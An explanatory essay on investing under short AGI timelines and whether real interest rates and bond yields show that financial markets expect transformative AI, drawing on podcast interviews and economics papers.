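# Investing on short AGI timelines, and whether financial markets are pricing AGI

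## The question put to people who expect AGI soon: how have you invested?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. A person's timelines are the probabilities they give to its possible arrival dates, and short timelines put it within about ten years. Many people with short timelines also expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or that ends humanity. Either outcome would change what a share, a bond or a pension is worth, so anyone who expects transformative AI within the decade has, in effect, a view on the price of almost everything, and can trade on it. Have they done so? And if prices look ordinary, is that evidence against their view?

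Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast of long interviews with AI researchers, economists and historians, has put both questions to his guests. In June 2023 he told Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and catastrophic risk, that real interest rates ought to be higher if AI were about to cause a boom or a collapse, and asked, "Has your portfolio changed since the analysis you did many years ago?" In June 2024 he asked Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI and then starting an investment firm, "What's your story for why AGI hasn't been priced in?" In an interview recorded at a 2024 conference, he asked the economist Tyler Cowen, "what does your portfolio look like?" In the Dwarkesh Podcast's November essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away, and that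 three months of debate changed his views "a ton".

The question is worth asking because a wrong forecast on a podcast does the forecaster little harm, while a wrong bet loses money. A correct bet could also pay well. Suppose a contract pays $100 if AGI arrives within ten years and trades at $3, roughly what it would fetch if buyers and sellers put the chance at 3%. Someone who puts the chance at 30% values the contract at $30 and expects, on average, to multiply the stake tenfold. Declining to buy at $3 calls for an explanation, though not necessarily a damning one, since the same person also sees a 70% chance of losing the whole stake.

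There are three possible explanations for market prices that show no sign of AGI arriving soon. First, the market may be right, and AGI may be further off than people who expect it soon believe. This explanation relies on the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market by trading on it. Second, prices may be unable to reveal that investors expect AGI soon, for instance because money would be worthless after AGI or nobody would be alive to collect. Third, the market may be wrong, in which case people who know better can bet against it. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued from low real interest rates that markets do not expect transformative AI. Their summary, which Tyler Cowen reposted in Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?*, allows for the first and third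 explanations but not the second.

### Bonds, real yields and short positions

Much of the argument relies on bonds, because a bond is a promise of payments that can extend decades ahead. A bond's yield is the yearly return it pays at its current price. A ten-year government bond that costs $100 and pays $5 a year has a yield of 5%. If people expect inflation of 2% a year, 2 points of that yield only make up for rising prices. The remaining return, about 3%, is the real interest rate. Some governments also sell inflation-linked bonds (TIPS in the United States), whose payments rise with prices. Their yield is a market measure of the real interest rate that doesn't require an estimate of inflation.

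Now suppose investors come to demand 6% on ten-year loans. Nobody will pay $100 for the old bond when the same money earns $6 a year elsewhere, so its price falls to about $93 and its owner loses $7. Someone with a short position, a bet that a price will fall, borrowed the bond, sold it for $100, bought it back for $93 and returned it. The short seller gains $7, minus fees and any interest the bond paid in the meantime, which the short seller owes to the bond's lender. A person who expects AGI to push interest rates up, and who thinks other investors have not noticed, would short the bond. If rates stay where they are for five years, that person pays five years of fees and interest.

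### What the guests own

Shulman told Patel that he avoided investing in the AI labs because of conflicts of interest. He held shares in the broader industry, where the firms are so large that one more investor hardly changes what they pay for capital. His choices drew on work from the 2010s, when he and others identified the firms that would gain if AI took off: ASML (which makes chip-making equipment), TSMC (which makes the chips), Nvidia and Google (which design them) and the big software companies. A portfolio of such firms beat the market. He mentioned no bet on interest rates.

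Aschenbrenner went much further and made investing on his forecast his job. His firm's first money came from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and by October 2025 it was a $1.5 billion hedge fund (Fortune, 2025). Even in what looks like the clearest case of someone acting on a forecast, a large position does not by itself show a confident belief. Aschenbrenner told Patel that a friend had joked that the firm was a perfect hedge for him. If AGI comes this decade, his intelligence loses its market value but the fund makes him rich, and if it does not, the fund does badly but he is still in his twenties and smart. A young professional whose salary AGI would wipe out has reason to buy AI shares as insurance, even at a fairly low probability of AGI.

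Cowen holds diversified mutual funds, weighted toward the United States, and does not trade. His wife works for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, whose rules bar the couple from derivatives, short positions and many individual stocks. He told Patel that he would probably invest the same way without the rules. Patel asked why he did not at least use more leverage (investing borrowed money), given that he expects AI to raise growth a little. Cowen replied that much of the extra return on shares may be in the past, that Silicon Valley's gains now stay in private companies, and that he is short of time rather than money. These reasons are sensible for someone with almost any timelines, so his portfolio is weak evidence about what he believes.

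That is awkward, because Cowen has used the same test on others. In their conversation of early 2024, Patel brought up Francis Fukuyama's worry that comfortable democracies lose the will to defend themselves. Cowen responded, "is he short the market?" He had once asked Fukuyama, who was not short. Cowen then offered a more forgiving version of the test, in which a person doesn't have to bet but should be able to name the asset whose price would move as the worry came true. People who are barred from trading, or too poor to trade much, can still take this version.

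### Whether the market knows better

Cowen thinks market prices are evidence against an AI growth explosion. Real interest rates and stock prices in late 2024 looked "startlingly normal" to him, and he told Patel that specialists in economic growth weren't predicting an explosion either. He estimates that AI will add about half a percentage point a year to growth, because regulation, energy supply and human resistance will slow its use. That would make the economy nearly a fifth larger after 35 years than it would otherwise have been, but people would barely notice the difference in any single year. If he is right, prices should look ordinary. But he is less sure of real interest rates as a guide than this suggests. When Patel asked him months earlier why interest rates have fallen over seven centuries, he cited what he calls Cowen's third law, that all propositions about real interest rates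 are wrong.

Shulman accepted that his view is "contrary to the efficient market hypothesis". He told Patel that if investors expected AI to make the world economy soar within ten years, AI companies would together make up a large fraction of the value of all the world's investments, and in 2023 their share was far smaller. He argued that investors were partway through changing their minds. In his account, universities and technology companies had for years spent far too little on computing power for neural networks, then corrected the mistake over a decade in steps that each multiplied the spending, and he expected shareholders to do the same. The success of his chosen stocks is consistent with this account, but also with the efficient market hypothesis, which allows for good news that nobody could have foreseen. A few winning stocks in one boom are not enough evidence to tell whether he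 had foresight or luck.

Patel pressed Aschenbrenner harder. If anyone can read the trend in AI progress and see that companies will buy far more chips and electricity than Wall Street's analysts forecast, he asked, "Shouldn't those analysts be broke by now?" Aschenbrenner answered that he used to believe in efficient markets and no longer does. He thinks small groups of smart people, such as those in San Francisco, can see some things before the rest of society. His precedent was COVID, when a similar crowd saw the pandemic coming, shorted the market and did well. He added that he might be wrong. The precedent is weaker than it sounds because it is a single episode, picked because it worked, and it played out over weeks, so the people who shorted the market did not have to hold a losing position for years. Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* makes the fuller case, and some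 experienced readers found it persuasive. Fortune (2025) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who spent two years at OpenAI, as writing that it argues the world has not come close to "pricing in" AI.

### When a bet would pay

A bet on AGI can pay off before AGI arrives, because prices move when other investors come to expect it. Aschenbrenner told Patel that if AGI were priced in tomorrow "you could maybe make 100x", and more by moving money between trades in the right order.

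Aschenbrenner and Shulman broadly agree on the order in which markets will react. Shulman expects the valuations of AI companies and chip makers to rise first. He expects interest rates to rise later, once enough investors see that capital put into AI can double quickly and refuse to lend it for less. In Aschenbrenner's account, Nvidia came first because AI was already a large part of its business, while at TSMC it was a couple of percent. If AI is half of a company's revenue and doubles twice, total revenue rises by 150%, but if AI is 2% of revenue, the same two doublings add only 6%. TSMC, memory makers and electricity utilities come next, followed by Google, once its AI revenue is big enough to matter to a company of that size. The last stage is what he calls "the big bond short", in which companies borrow enormous sums for data centers and robot factories, households that expect to be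 rich see less reason to save, and real interest rates climb. He saw a serious chance of real rates above 10% by the end of the decade and wanted to buy cheap insurance that pays off in that case.

Patel then asked whether an account at Fidelity, the brokerage, would mean anything in an economy growing by 50% a year. Aschenbrenner thinks property rights will hold. If investors instead doubt that they could collect or spend their winnings, they will not bid for the trades that pay off latest, and the prices of those trades will be poor evidence of what investors expect.

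Investors who are right about AGI can still lose money through bad timing. Patel reminded Aschenbrenner of investors who understood early that the internet would be huge but lost money in the dot-com boom by buying and selling at the wrong moments. Aschenbrenner said his top priority was to avoid ruin, and that the fund had to be able to survive being wrong, for example if AI stagnated for a year. AI companies face the same problem on a larger scale. In February 2026 Patel interviewed Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and titled one chapter "If AGI is imminent, why not buy more compute?" According to Fortune (2026), Amodei answered that he is confident the technology will arrive soon but less certain when the revenue will, and that even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. His restraint doesn't seem to reflect doubt that AGI is near. People can sincerely expect AGI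 within a few years and still bet less than their forecast seems to call for, because they would gain nothing from being right if the bet bankrupted them a year before AGI arrived.

The asset's time horizon also has to extend to the predicted event. When Patel applied Cowen's test to Cowen's own fear that nuclear weapons will one day cost $50,000, Cowen named the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US stocks to swing over the next month, and said it would rise at some point but "probably not soon". A one-month index cannot reflect a danger that is decades away, though thirty-year bond prices could in principle reflect an AGI that is ten years away.

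### AI profits and transformative AI

Investors can expect AI to make a great deal of money without expecting it to transform the economy. Nvidia's sales over the next decade may match its shareholders' expectations even if the economy grows at 2 or 3% a year, as Cowen's forecast roughly implies. Shulman's shares would do well in that case too, so owning them is only weak evidence of his more extreme expectations.

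The two beliefs can push share prices in opposite directions. By a standard formula, a share whose dividend grows at a steady rate forever is worth next year's dividend divided by the gap between the return investors require and the growth rate. With a dividend of $4, a required return of 7% and growth of 3%, the share is worth $4 / 0.04, or $100. If AI triples this one company's profits and leaves the rest of the economy unchanged, the dividend becomes $12 and the share is worth $300. If AI instead speeds up the whole economy, the dividend might still start at $4 but grow by 5% a year, while higher real interest rates lift the required return to 10%. The share would then be worth $4 / 0.05, or $80. Aschenbrenner expects something like this in the late stage of his sequence, with shares falling because the rise in interest rates outweighs the rise in growth.

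Stock prices are therefore poor evidence of whether investors expect transformative AI, even when AI stocks soar or the stock market is weak. If Cowen is right that private companies will keep most of the gains, public share prices may understate even the ordinary profits. Long-term real interest rates depend much more on how fast people expect the whole economy to grow, and on whether they expect to be alive to enjoy that growth, than on which company wins or who owns it.

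## The argument that low real interest rates show markets do not expect transformative AI

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published their argument, *AGI and the EMH* (efficient market hypothesis), on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023, within two months of ChatGPT's release. They reasoned that people have little reason to save if they expect AI to make them rich or to kill them. When people save less, less money is available to lend, so interest rates rise. Long-term real interest rates should therefore be high if investors take either outcome seriously, but they were low at the end of 2022.

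### The Ramsey rule

Consider a household that can spend a dollar now or lend it for a year at a real interest rate r. Two things make next year's dollar worth less to it than today's. One is impatience, which economists write as ρ and which includes the risk of dying before the money comes back. The other is growth. A household that will be richer next year gets less out of an extra dollar then, so it would rather have the dollar now. If its spending grows at a rate g, the extra dollar loses about σg of its value, where σ is the strength of consumption smoothing, the wish to spread spending evenly over time. With σ = 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. The household has no reason to lend or borrow more when the interest rate exactly makes up for both losses:

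r = ρ + σg

This is the Ramsey rule. If the rate were lower, people would want to borrow more against their expected future wealth than others would want to lend, which would push the rate back up.

Chow and colleagues set σ at 1 and ρ at 1%. Growth of 2% a year then gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. They took the 30% figure from Tom Davidson, a researcher who uses it as the threshold for "explosive growth". At that pace the economy doubles in under three years. Real rates in their data never exceeded 5%.

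The risk of extinction raises real interest rates through ρ. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and expects an unchanged income otherwise. If this person borrows $10 at a real rate of 0%, the expected repayment is only $5, because half the time nobody will be left to collect. Borrowing stops being a bargain only at a rate of 100%, when the borrower would owe $20. A lender who sees the same risk needs that $20 to break even. This calculation already allows for the objection that people who fear extinction should plan for the case where humanity survives, since savings are useless otherwise. The lender still lends, but wants twice as much back if humanity survives.

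Both outcomes would push the real rate up, so a low rate counts against both. The appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) draws the same inference and suggests that other prices could be used to distinguish the two. If investors expected deadly AI, productive assets would be cheap and things people enjoy owning would be expensive, because everyone would be trying to spend their wealth while they still could.

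### What the model predicts

Chow and colleagues needed a probability of transformative AI arriving in each year to forecast interest rates. They used the forecast of Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated when computers would match the computing power of the human brain. Smoothed out, her 2022 forecast gives transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving in each year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. In the model, the economy grows 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. There is then a 15% chance that the AI is misaligned (pursues goals that conflict with human values) and causes extinction. Otherwise, growth jumps to 30% a year.

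Without any prospect of transformative AI, the model puts the 30-year real rate at 2.8%. With Cotra's probabilities, it puts the rate at 5.9%.

The result is easy to check by hand. Cotra's yearly chances add up to about a 63% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2052, which leaves a 37% chance that it doesn't. If every arrival meant extinction, repayment of a 30-year loan would be of use to the lender in only 37% of cases, so the lender would want about 2.7 times the usual repayment. That adds 3.4% a year over 30 years and raises the rate from 2.8% to 6.3%, which matches the model's figure for certain misalignment. The model's figure for certain alignment is only slightly lower, at 5.8%, because after 20 years of 30% growth people would spend about 190 times as much as before, and the repaid dollar would be of almost no use to them.

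The timing of AI matters far more than its alignment:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and had averaged 0.7% over the year. In autumn 2021, Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, so its buyers agreed to lose purchasing power over the life of the bond. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years, and that they did not seem to give it high odds even within 30 to 50 years.

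The first conclusion is much better supported than the second. Even without AI, the model predicts a real interest rate of 2.8%, while the actual rate was 1.6%. The paper treats this error as a known flaw of such simple models and relies on how much AI changes the predicted rate, which is reasonable when the change is 6.5 or 13 percentage points. But the model's error of 1.2 points is as large as the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. The actual rate also rose by 2 points during 2022, which the paper attributes to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. An investor who gave transformative AI a 20% chance by 2043 could therefore have found the rates of 2022 reasonable.

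The 13-point figure also depends on the risk assumed after 2027. The model gives even odds of transformative AI by 2027 and keeps the same yearly chance afterwards, which leaves only about a 1 in 64 chance that it hasn't arrived by 2052. If someone instead gives even odds to extinction by 2027 and sees no danger in the 25 years after that, the same arithmetic raises the 30-year rate by only about 2.4 points, but the five-year rate by about 15. Rates on shorter loans are therefore a better test of very short timelines, and they were not unusual either. The ten-year real rate at the end of 2022 was also 1.6%.

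### Whether growth and real rates move together

The Ramsey rule is theory, so Chow and colleagues looked for the link between real interest rates and growth in past data. They compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years, and found that higher yields were followed by faster growth. Taken literally, the fitted line predicts growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade from the American ten-year rate of 1.6%, and 0.7% from the British rate of −0.2%. Nominal bond yields and nominal growth showed a similar pattern in data from 39 countries going back to 1954. Chow and colleagues consider this weaker evidence because swings in inflation can drive both.

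They acknowledge that the periods overlap, that the four economies rise and fall together, and that a correlation does not show that expected growth caused the higher rates. The American data begin in 1999, the Australian in 1995, the Canadian in 1991 and the British in 1985, so up to 2022 the four datasets together contain only about ten separate decades. None of those decades had growth anywhere near 30%. The data support the direction of the effect, but the estimate of its size in an AI boom comes entirely from the model.

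Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) improved on this in two ways in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the academic paper that grew out of the post. First, they collected professional forecasters' long-term inflation expectations for 89 countries, which let them work out real rates where no inflation-linked bonds exist. Second, they tried to isolate the effect of expected growth on real rates, both by comparing changes in forecasters' growth expectations with changes in real rates and by using valuable new patents as a source of news about growth. They report that higher expected growth raises long-term real rates, but that over a year or two the influence runs the other way, with high rates slowing the economy.

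The paper reports finding almost no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates, so it relies on studies of how individuals behave when their own life expectancy changes. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people who expect to die sooner invest less in the future. They can't show how bond prices react when everyone faces the same risk, or whether investors would act on a risk they know only from arguments.

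### The 2026 version, and how Halperin reads the market now

The paper's June 2026 revision kept the central claim but with more exceptions. The 2023 post had said that explosive growth would raise real rates under "every mainstream economic model". *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) explains that an appendix to the June revision lists models in which rates stay flat or fall. In one group of models, AI keeps inventing new things to buy, so money stays valuable to people who are already rich.

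The new version also discusses precautionary saving, the extra saving people do when they are unsure of their future income. Suppose AI will either double a household's spending next year or halve it, with equal odds. With σ = 1, an extra dollar next year is worth half as much to the household as a dollar today if its spending doubles, and twice as much if its spending halves. The average is 1.25 times today's value, so the household wants to save more even though it expects its spending to grow by 25% on average. The 2023 baseline left little room for this effect because it assumed that AI would either make everyone rich or kill everyone.

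Halperin now uses interest rates mainly to argue against the most extreme forecasts. On 31 March 2026, when he recorded the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, which he said was the highest in 20 or 25 years. He thought that borrowing to build data centers was probably pushing rates up a little, and that monetary policy explained most of the rise since the pandemic. He thought growth of 30%, or even 10%, would show up clearly in interest rates. Growth of 5% would be astounding by American standards, but he thought it would be hard to detect from them.

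In *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, a September 2025 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Halperin called himself "substantially more bullish" than markets, though low rates made him less worried that AGI would arrive by 2027. When Benzell and Fradkin asked for his odds in *Basil Halperin*, an episode of their economics podcast, he gave a 10 to 15% chance of "things getting really crazy" before 2030, 50 to 80% for some time between 2035 and 2050, and 10 to 20% for later or never. These odds put the chance by mid-century higher than Cotra's probabilities did. In his own 2023 model, they would imply a real interest rate several percentage points above the actual rate at the time. He described the interest-rate argument as an outside "sanity check" and declined to say how much a given rise in rates would change his odds.

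Benzell, an economist, had dismissed the original post as "so dumb". He had been working on scenarios in which AI automates most jobs but rates stay low because investors still want to put a great deal of money into safe assets. Halperin won him over by pointing out that the argument doesn't cover those scenarios. It covers only extinction and growth of about 30% a year, so someone who expects AGI soon but thinks it will bring much slower growth can accept all of it.

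### Whether informed investors would move the rate

Even if low real interest rates show that markets don't expect transformative AI, someone with short timelines should treat that as evidence against their view only if people who know about AI have had a chance to affect those rates.

One reader argued in a comment under the Chow and colleagues post that almost nobody at trading firms was studying AI timelines and interest rates, and that anyone who was had too little money to affect prices. Share prices predict company profits well, in this reader's view, because many traders study companies for a living and those who do it well get more money to trade with. The reader wrote that "market prices aren't mystical, they're aggregations of traders' cognition." Other readers doubted that traders were neglecting the question, given how much attention AI was getting. One recalled that SoftBank,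 the Japanese investment group, had justified its heavy spending on technology companies with something like short timelines.

Halperin replies that prices reflect the beliefs of the marginal trader, the one who is just willing to buy or sell, and that this trader is probably better informed than the average person. But when Benzell and Fradkin pressed him, he said that economists have surprisingly little theory about prices when investors disagree. He suggested that the growth rate in the Ramsey rule is something like an average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by wealth and perhaps by risk tolerance.

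Suppose people who think transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2027 own 1% of all wealth, and everyone else ignores it. A simple average weighted by wealth, with 13 points for the first group and zero for the second, raises the real rate by 0.13 points, which nobody would notice. If the first group owns 10%, the rate rises by 1.3 points, about the size of the model's error. The $1.5 billion in Aschenbrenner's fund in 2025 is less than a ten-thousandth of the $17 trillion of US government bonds in private hands when the post appeared. If rates reflect beliefs weighted by wealth, low rates show that the owners of most wealth do not expect transformative AI, which hardly anyone disputes, but not that the best-informed investors agree with them.

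A small group can still move a price if correcting it is profitable enough to attract large positions and other people's money. Share prices become accurate this way. A trader who thinks one chip maker is too cheap can buy it and short a rival, which limits the damage from a general slump, and will learn from the next few earnings reports whether they were right. A trader betting on the general level of interest rates has no rival to short, and inflation, central banks and government deficits constantly move rates. Another reader pointed out that nobody at Jane Street, a large trading firm, bets the firm's money on interest rates for years at a time. Someone there who wanted to would have to leave and find backers with hundreds of millions of dollars.

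Halperin accepts part of this. He told the Future of Life Institute that markets are worse at pricing distant events. For example, the betting odds of presidential candidates with no hope of winning stay too high for years before an election, because betting against them ties up money that could earn more elsewhere. Yet professionals do trade real interest rates, as Halperin did in his first job, trading inflation-linked bonds at a hedge fund. The potential profit is also large, since by the paper's rough estimate a rise of three percentage points in long-term rates would take about $1 trillion off the value of US government bonds. The appeal of such a bet depends on how long it takes to pay off, since a 60% return is excellent within a year but amounts to less than 5% a year over ten years.

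The post's historical examples don't settle the matter. In one, the economist Armen Alchian worked out that the hydrogen bomb contained lithium, because the shares of lithium producers had soared while those of other metal producers had not. Prices revealed a secret in that case, but it concerns the value of one group of shares relative to another, which traders are paid to get right. COVID, the precedent Aschenbrenner gave Patel, is a closer comparison because it affected the whole market. Readers of the post disagreed over whether the crash that began on 20 February 2020 came late. Some had been stocking up on supplies two weeks earlier. Others noted that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases. Even if the market was late, it was only a few weeks behind.

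Informed investors might also leave the price alone because a bet on short timelines may tie up their money until money stops mattering. One reader imagined winning such a bet and ending up with "8-figure assets but 3 years left of (normal) life". A person who expects that might sensibly skip the bet and spend more now. Spending more raises the interest rate, as the Ramsey rule predicts, but only slightly. Someone who stops saving $40,000 a year reduces the supply of loans by that amount, whereas a hedge fund with the same belief could short bonds worth hundreds of millions.

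Chow and colleagues anticipated this objection, replying that refusing the bet on these grounds requires assuming both that AI will take over practically overnight and that investors will fail to see it coming until then. They added that people who believe both should still borrow at today's low rates and spend the money, for example on AI safety, because that makes sense whether or not market prices ever adjust. This is sound advice for the borrower, but it does little to defend the inference from prices, because few people can borrow for 30 years at anything like the government's rate, and their income and collateral limit how much they can borrow, however strong their beliefs.

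The last objection holds only if other investors fail to update before AGI arrives. A short position in bonds pays off when they update, so if they do so five years before AGI, the short seller has five years to spend the profit. The objection that nobody is paid to correct the general interest rate holds even if other investors update in time, as long as nobody can predict when, because an unpredictable wait is enough to keep professionals away. The shortage of informed capital can keep today's rate low whatever other investors do later. But the shortage would not last if they were about to update, because quick profits would bring more money to the investors who updated first.

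Very short timelines weaken some of these objections and strengthen others. If AGI is three years away, a bet on it need not tie up money for a decade, and Halperin trusts markets more at short horizons for this reason. But other investors then have only three years to change their minds, and the winners have even less time to spend what they make. Fradkin doubted that interest rates would give early warning. He expected that by the time enough investors believed in 30% growth, other economic statistics would already have made it obvious. Halperin disagreed, because rates can rise as soon as people expect the technology, long before anyone has built it.

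## What bond yields have done since, and what could explain it

The 30-year real interest rate in the United States has roughly doubled since the end of 2022, when it was 1.6%. Yicai's Chinese market report *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026) gives it as 3.31% on 3 December 2026. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish predicted that real rates would rise if investors came to expect transformative AI. But yields have tended to fall around the release of new AI models, when investors presumably learn something about AI progress.

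### Yields around the release of new models

Andrews and Farboodi examined how US government bond yields moved before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Their main window runs from 30 trading days before a release to 30 after it. The labs released models so often in 2025 that many windows overlap, so a regression divides each day's change in yields among nearby releases. On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

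Thirty dates is a small sample, and yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi checked how often chance alone would produce such a fall. Their permutation test generates 5,000 sets of random release dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real set, and measures how yields moved around them. This test can mislead if labs time their releases in response to one another. They also ran a time-shift test, which avoids that problem by keeping the real dates and sliding the whole history of yields backward or forward by up to 199 trading days. That test assumes the bond market behaves much the same throughout, and it has to leave out releases after early July 2025.

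With a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and a correction for testing many bonds at once, a pattern this strong would appear by chance about 4% of the time in the permutation test and 8% in the time-shift test. With the 30-day window, the figures are 13% and 15%. The evidence that yields fall around releases is fairly good, but it is weaker that they stay down for six weeks.

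Yields fell mainly around releases that brought good news about AI progress, as judged by forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. The site's median forecast for when the first general AI system will appear became earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. By the permutation test, chance would produce a fall like the one around the 17 less than 1% of the time in the shorter window and 4% of the time in the longer one. Yields did not move unusually around the other 13.

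If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the disappointing releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the forecast chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose by 1.3 percentage points on average around the 17 good releases, but also by 0.5 points around the disappointing ones. This is weak evidence, because forecasters already put that chance above 95% by the autumn of 2023 and hardly changed it afterwards. Andrews and Farboodi also cite Daniel Björkegren's finding that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open-weight ones, which anyone can download. If that finding holds up, investors are reacting to something more specific than the pace of AI progress.

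Another problem is that yields start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Outside testers had early access to some of the models, but it is hard to see why the Treasury market would react two weeks ahead. Long windows also include other news, such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank four days before OpenAI released GPT-4, although dropping any single date leaves the results much the same.

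Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, used windows of only three days. Over the 75 trading days in those windows, the ten-year real yield fell by nearly one percentage point in total, while on other days it tended to rise. Their four estimates of the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, fell by 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points over the same days. These results are statistically borderline. The two studies also use nearly the same list of releases, so the second is more a check on the method than independent confirmation.

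### What falling yields could mean

Andrews and Farboodi found that the average AI model release lowered real rates on loans starting ten years ahead by 0.098 percentage points relative to ordinary days. Under the simplest model, a version of the Ramsey rule, this could mean that investors cut the yearly chance they assign to an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, where the outcome is either extinction or such abundance that an extra dollar is useless. It could instead mean that they cut their forecast of consumption growth. The rule multiplies growth by the strength of people's preference for smooth consumption, so if that strength is 2, a cut of 0.049 percentage points in forecast annual growth would be enough.

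Both readings are hard to believe. Over 30 releases, the cuts add up to 1.47 points of yearly growth, enough to slow an economy growing at 1.8% a year to about 0.3%. On the other reading, they take a total of 2.93 points off the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Investors would have had to put that chance at about 3% a year at the end of 2022, roughly Cotra's forecast, when the 30-year real rate was only 1.6%. Expectations could have recovered between releases, but it would be odd for them to fall when new models came out and rise the rest of the time.

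Bond prices are another reason to doubt that extreme outcomes fully explain the fall in yields. If nobody will care about money in 2045, ordinary and inflation-linked bonds due that year lose value in the same proportion. But around AI releases, long-dated ordinary bonds gained value relative to inflation-linked ones. Andrews and Farboodi consider the model's assumptions implausible, and they discuss several ways yields could fall while investors expect faster growth.

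One explanation is that the people who set bond prices may not be the people who gain from AI. In a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, AI moves wealth toward households that own risky assets such as shares. Households that rely on wages and safe bonds may expect to become poorer, so they want to save more. According to his abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%, and the extra return that shares pay over safe assets rises from 6% to over 20%. Ricardo Caballero's model also starts from unequal gains, but relies on the rich saving a larger share of their wealth. An AI boom that makes them richer adds to total savings and pushes rates down, even if everyone else gains too.

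Another explanation is that AI makes government debt safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron point out that tax revenue rises with economic growth, while most government spending does not. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, now about $32 trillion, and lower nominal yields by about 0.7 points. Their post also gives a drop of about 1 point for the same scenario, so the estimate is rough. It also assumes that Congress won't return the extra revenue through tax cuts, as it did in the early 2000s.

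If yields fell because US government debt looked safer, insurance against a default should get cheaper around model releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent change in its price. Greater fiscal safety would also lower yields mainly by reducing the extra return investors demand for holding long-term government debt, which doesn't explain why Christensen and Rudebusch's estimates of the natural rate fell too. Fiscal safety may account for part of the fall in yields, but probably not all of it.

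Precautionary saving could also be a factor. The bond manager PIMCO suggests in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* that households facing a greater risk of losing their jobs to AI may save more and hold the money in safe assets. Using a simple model, Andrews and Farboodi find little role for uncertainty. Uncertainty about long-run growth compounds over time, so it should lower the longest-term rates the most, and they found no such pattern. But their test concerns uncertainty about the growth of the whole economy, and a worker who is sure the economy will grow can still worry about being laid off in three years.

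Christensen and Rudebusch also suggest that investors may expect the Federal Reserve to keep rates lower because of AI, an explanation that has little to do with households. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, has called AI "structurally disinflationary", meaning that it holds down prices by raising the economy's capacity. If investors expect lower rates for this reason, each impressive new model could lower yields whatever they think about AGI. Christensen and Rudebusch note that neither saving rates nor surveys of inflation expectations support any of these explanations.

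Nicholas Decker raises a more basic objection in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, which Marginal Revolution published in January 2025. He argues that economic growth can mean more of the same goods, or better and entirely new ones. If goods keep the same price but become much better, a future dollar buys more satisfaction, so people may want to save more.

This explanation holds only in some cases. Suppose that quality doubles and people spend as many dollars as before. Each dollar now buys twice as much, but with σ = 1 people value each extra unit half as much, so the two effects cancel. For saving to rise, consumption smoothing has to be weaker (σ below 1), or the goods have to be so new that having plenty of everything else doesn't make people want them less. A cure for aging might be new enough, but a better television probably wouldn't be.

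These explanations weaken the argument that investors who expected an AI boom would have driven real rates up. The 2023 argument also held that people who expect extinction would save less, which would raise rates too. The explanations weaken that part much less, because none of them gives such people a reason to save.

Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), points in the opposite direction. In its model, AI takes over all human labor, and each household receives a share of the AI's earnings in proportion to the capital it owns at that moment. Households therefore rush to acquire capital beforehand, but since they are identical, they all save equally and none gets ahead. Bonds don't count toward the share, so nobody will hold them unless they pay much more than capital does. One-year interest rates rise to about 10% with Cotra's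 probabilities and 16% with those from Metaculus, compared with about 3% when wealth doesn't affect how the AI's earnings are divided.

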